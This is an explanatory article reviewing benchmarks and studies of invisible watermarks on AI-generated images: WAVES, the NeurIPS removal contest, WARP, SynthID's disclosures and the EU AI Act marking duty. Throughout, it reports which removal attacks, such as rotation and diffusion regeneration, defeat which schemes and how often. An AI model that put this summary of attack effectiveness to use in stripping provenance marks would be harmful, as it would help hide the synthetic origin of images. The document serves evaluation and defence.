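Error-correcting codes add redundant bits so that a decoder can repair a limited number of errors, which could help any scheme that hides a message. Tancik and colleagues already used one to carry a 56-bit message in StegaStamp's 100 bits. However, such a code could not recover Stable Signature's message after diffusion regeneration if the extracted bits are close to random.

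The last proposal is to put several watermarks in the same image. For example, Stable Signature could make up for StegaStamp's weakness to cropping, but neither is reliable under rotation or strong blur. If the owner flagged an image whenever either detector found a watermark, false alarms could nearly double unless the owner made both detection thresholds stricter.

The table gives average detection across all attacks in each family, with the result for the most effective attack in brackets.

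| Attack family | StegaStamp | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 78% (rotation, 36%) | 73% (blur, 0%) | 73% (combined geometric edits, 28%) |
| Regeneration | 96% (four diffusion passes, 91%) | 12% (four diffusion passes, 0%) | 66% (four diffusion passes, 44%) |
| Adversarial embedding | 100% | Over 99% | 83% (same VAE as the generator, 45%) |
| Surrogate detector | 100% | Over 99% | 66% (images from two users, 49%) |

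## Have later tests confirmed the findings?

Later tests support the main results of WAVES. Rotation and regeneration still defeat most watermarks, and StegaStamp is still among the hardest to remove. But a competition showed that determined attackers can do better than the attacks in WAVES, and some newer watermarks survive regeneration much better than most.

### The NeurIPS competition

In 2024 the researchers behind WAVES ran a watermark-removal contest at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. According to the contest website, NeurIPS's *Erasing the Invisible* (2024), teams received watermarked images, altered them and uploaded the results. The organisers scored how well each team removed the watermarks and preserved the images, both of which WAVES also measures. Teams in the black-box track did not know which watermarking method they faced, while those in the beige-box track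 knew the method but not its parameters.

*A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. On average, the top five teams in each track removed the watermark from at least 89 percent of the images while keeping image quality high. Attackers who knew the watermarking method also defeated StegaStamp, the strongest scheme in WAVES. Unlike WAVES, the contest used human judges. They chose the winners, so a team could not win with images that scored well on automatic quality metrics but looked bad.

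WAVES runs a fixed list of attacks, so it can show that a watermark fails but not that it is safe. If the best regeneration attack on the list leaves 91 percent of StegaStamp's marks detectable, an attack not on the list may still remove more, so 91 percent is an upper bound on how well the watermark resists regeneration in general.

The teams had more than seven weeks to look for better attacks and saw updated scores as they went. An attacker without access to the detector gets no such feedback. But if the owner makes the detector public, anyone can check whether an altered image still carries the watermark and try again.

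### Editing with generative models

A watermark can also disappear when nobody is trying to remove it. Someone who asks an AI editor to turn a dog into a cat may erase the mark without knowing it was there, because the editor generates new pixels for much of the picture. WAVES tests regeneration, but not edits that follow a user's instructions.

According to Abud and colleagues, the 2025 benchmark W-Bench tests 11 watermarks against 13 kinds of change, including edits to all or part of an image and the conversion of a still image into video. Most of the watermarks failed after generative editing. All 11 were post-processing schemes, which add the watermark to a finished image, so the results do not show how watermarks added during generation would fare.

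### WARP, a larger benchmark

Abud and colleagues included both types in WARP, which they published in September 2026. They criticise WAVES for evaluating only three watermarks, and point out that the existing benchmarks mostly predate the best current schemes. Their main criticism is fair, although they list 20 attacks for WAVES when it has 26. WARP covers 26 post-processing and six in-processing watermarks and 34 attacks, which required more than 2.8 million processed images. It allows one false alarm per ten thousand unmarked images, a tenth of the rate WAVES allows.

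StegaStamp was again the most robust post-processing scheme overall, but it also altered images the most, with the worst PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS in that comparison. Two newer schemes balance robustness and image quality better. Robust-Wide, trained to survive AI editing, was nearly as robust as StegaStamp. InvisMark was the least visible, with a PSNR of about 50 decibels, and was still reasonably robust.

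Rotation was a common weakness, as in WAVES. Rotating an image by 30 degrees defeated many schemes that had survived compression, noise and moderate cropping. The schemes that did better mostly had a built-in way to realign the image before reading the mark. SyncSeal offers this as an add-on for other watermarks. An and colleagues had suggested training on a wider range of edits, but WARP's results suggest that realignment handles rotation more reliably.

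Regeneration was the most effective attack. The strongest versions used FLUX, a newer image generator than the one in WAVES, and pushed detection towards zero for the vast majority of post-processing schemes. The regenerated images also scored at or near the top of all attacked images, and above the watermarked originals, on automatic quality ratings based on each image alone.

This exposes a limit of the WAVES quality score, which partly measures how much an attacked image differs from the image before the attack. That difference doesn't matter to someone who wants a convincing picture but doesn't need to keep a particular one unchanged. The opposite happened with rotation, which was penalised heavily by metrics that compare the two versions, while ratings of the rotated picture alone stayed mostly unchanged. Abud and colleagues conclude that the comparisons overstate the damage, which supports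 the earlier doubt about rotation's place in the WAVES rankings.

In WAVES, An and colleagues found that adversarial embedding attacks seriously weakened only Tree-Ring. But when Abud and colleagues varied the strength of such attacks in WARP, one of the most vulnerable schemes was a post-processing watermark that uses the same extractor as Stable Signature. The results need not conflict, because WARP measured misread bits in this test, and a detector can tolerate several of those. WAVES also limited how much an attacker could change each pixel.

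Abud and colleagues also checked whether image size affects the results. They tested 24 post-processing schemes on five datasets. The ranking of the schemes hardly changed across the datasets, but the detection rate, averaged over the attacks, rose from 59 percent on images of 299 by 299 pixels to 72.5 percent on images of about 2040 by 1300.

Fine damage, such as that from JPEG compression, does less harm to watermarks in larger images, because most decoders shrink a large image before reading it, which averages out the damage. Under one JPEG setting, the share of wrongly read bits fell from 20 percent on the smallest images to 7 percent on the largest. Regeneration lost much less of its effect, because it replaces the image's content instead of adding small errors. The order of schemes in a benchmark is therefore more likely to carry over to other images than the exact percentages.

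Another experiment tested whether adding a second watermark to an image removes the first. Most schemes lost the original mark when the second came from the same method, but post-processing marks were fairly resistant to other methods. In-processing marks were almost immune. This somewhat supports the WAVES proposal to put several watermarks in one image, provided they come from different methods, although each extra mark changes the image further.

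### Why marking during generation is not enough

Abud and colleagues conclude that only in-processing watermarks reliably survive regeneration. Gaussian Shading and MaXsive did best, and both mark the starting noise, as Tree-Ring does. Gaussian Shading encodes a 256-bit message by choosing which part of the bell curve the noise values come from. MaXsive adds an X-shaped template, which lets the detector correct rotation and similar changes before it reads the rest of the mark.

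The conclusion is too broad to apply to all in-processing watermarks. In WAVES, a single diffusion pass erased nearly all of Stable Signature's marks and more than a third of Tree-Ring's, though both are in-processing schemes. Where the signal ends up matters more. Stable Signature leaves a faint pattern in the pixels, like a post-processing mark, while a mark in the starting noise, such as Tree-Ring's, affects the picture's composition, which regeneration is meant to preserve.

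Even two watermarks that are both placed in the starting noise can perform very differently. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, tested eight watermarks of this broad type with five AI editors. For each of 100 image captions, they requested five kinds of edit, such as swapping an object or changing the style. They then applied seven other changes, one at a time, including JPEG compression and blur. The table gives the range of detection rates across the five editors for four of the schemes, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

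| Watermark | After editing | After editing and one further change |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR | 100% | 99% or more |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | Over 99% |

HSTR and HSQR also use patterns in a Fourier transform, so that choice alone cannot explain Tree-Ring's weakness. Lee and Cho found a better predictor in how clearly the detector separates marked from unmarked images before any editing. They measure this with

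d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √((σ₁² + σ₀²)/2)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average detector scores for marked and unmarked images, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of those scores.

An invented example shows why the starting value matters. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the owner allows one false alarm per hundred unmarked images. A scheme with a d′ of 4 then detects about 95 percent of marked images, and one with a d′ of 8 detects practically all of them. If editing reduces each d′ to 60 percent of its original value, the first scheme detects only about 53 percent, while the second still detects 99 percent. In the experiment, one edit left the schemes with between 56 and 70 percent of their original d′.

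When Lee and Cho embedded the marks of Tree-Ring and HSTR more strongly, separation after editing rose in every case, though the images matched their unmarked versions less closely. Tree-Ring's poor results may therefore partly reflect how strongly its inventors chose to embed it. The measure predicted the results of new schemes only moderately well, and Lee and Cho could not calculate it for Gaussian Shading. That scheme's detector needed only 147 of 256 bits to match, so it could misread 109 and still find the mark.

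Zhao and colleagues detected nearly all Tree-Ring marks after regeneration, which conflicts with the WAVES results. Lee and Cho allowed about as many false alarms as Zhao and colleagues did, but their detection rates are closer to those in WAVES. Their results do not resolve the disagreement, because an editor changes a picture more than regeneration does.

### Routine processing and deliberate removal

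In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 25 configurations of post-processing image watermarks against 32 routine changes such as compression, resizing and cropping. They say this measures whether a mark survives ordinary sharing, not whether it withstands deliberate removal, a distinction WAVES does not make.

PixelSeal gave the best balance among the image watermarks in their test, so it is a reasonable choice for labelling images when users have no reason to hide the images' origin. But that result is little evidence of how well it would do in a contest like the one at NeurIPS.

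Kazempourradi and colleagues also found a problem with false positives, which is separate from robustness. The detector supplied with TrustMark, a post-processing watermark, uses an error-correcting code. It reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3 percent of unmarked images, depending on the version, while WAVES allows only 0.1 percent.

Yet when Abud and colleagues tested TrustMark on 100,000 unmarked images, a threshold calculated from the coin-toss model worked almost as well as a measured one. The difference probably arises because they compared the extracted bits with one known message. Random bits are much more likely to pass a detector that accepts any message its error-correcting code can repair. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise checking for the expected message. Published detection rates, including those in WAVES, apply only if the owner controls false alarms in the same way as the study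 that reported them.

They also tested fingerprints, which are short codes computed from an image and stored in a registry so the owner can look up copies. A fingerprint needs no hidden signal, but it can match the wrong image. Watermarks and fingerprints often failed on different copies, and together they recognised 69 percent of the altered images.

### What Google has disclosed about SynthID

WAVES did not test Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and gives results for SynthID-O, a version Google offers to partners. Like StegaStamp, SynthID adds the watermark after the image is generated, using an encoder and decoder trained together. Google chose this design so that one system could mark images from all its generators, including future ones.

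Gowal and colleagues applied 30 ordinary changes to 10,000 photographs, first at random strengths and then at the most severe setting for each change. Their comparison included StegaStamp and the Watermark Anything Model (WAM), the best of the other schemes overall. The table gives detection rates at one false alarm per thousand.

| Changes | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% | About 72% |
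| All 30, most severe | 99.72% | 83.4% | About 67% |
| Spatial changes, random strength | 99.98% | 84.3% | About 25% |
| Combined changes, most severe | 98.06% | 56.0% | About 27% |
| Noise, random strength | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |

As in WAVES, StegaStamp withstands noise here but not changes that move pixels around. Human raters found that it added visible flaws to more images than any other scheme in the test, which agrees with WARP's automatic metrics.

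The test by Gowal and colleagues is more rigorous than WAVES in one respect. They set the detection threshold using unmarked images that had gone through the most severe changes, so unlike the false-alarm rate in WAVES, theirs accounts for edited images.

However, Google tested its own system, and the published detection rates cover only ordinary changes. Gowal and colleagues say they made sure SynthID withstood weak regeneration with readily available models such as VAEs, but they give no figures for this, for diffusion regeneration or for adversarial attacks. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks at scale too expensive. The results also come from the partner version, which may not perform exactly like the one in Google's products.

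Google can update its SynthID detector when it learns of a new attack, but it cannot strengthen the watermark in images that people have already downloaded. One protection Gowal and colleagues mention is limiting how often someone can query the detector. Such limits have become more relevant since Google opened its public SynthID website in October 2026, because repeated checks could help an attacker refine a removal attempt.

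### The marking rule in EU law

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable through machine-readable marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, or on 2 December for systems already on the market before August. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that the Act names no technique and sets no threshold. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained*, from Tech Policy Press, says the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* encourages providers to combine watermarks with metadata and other tools, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements.
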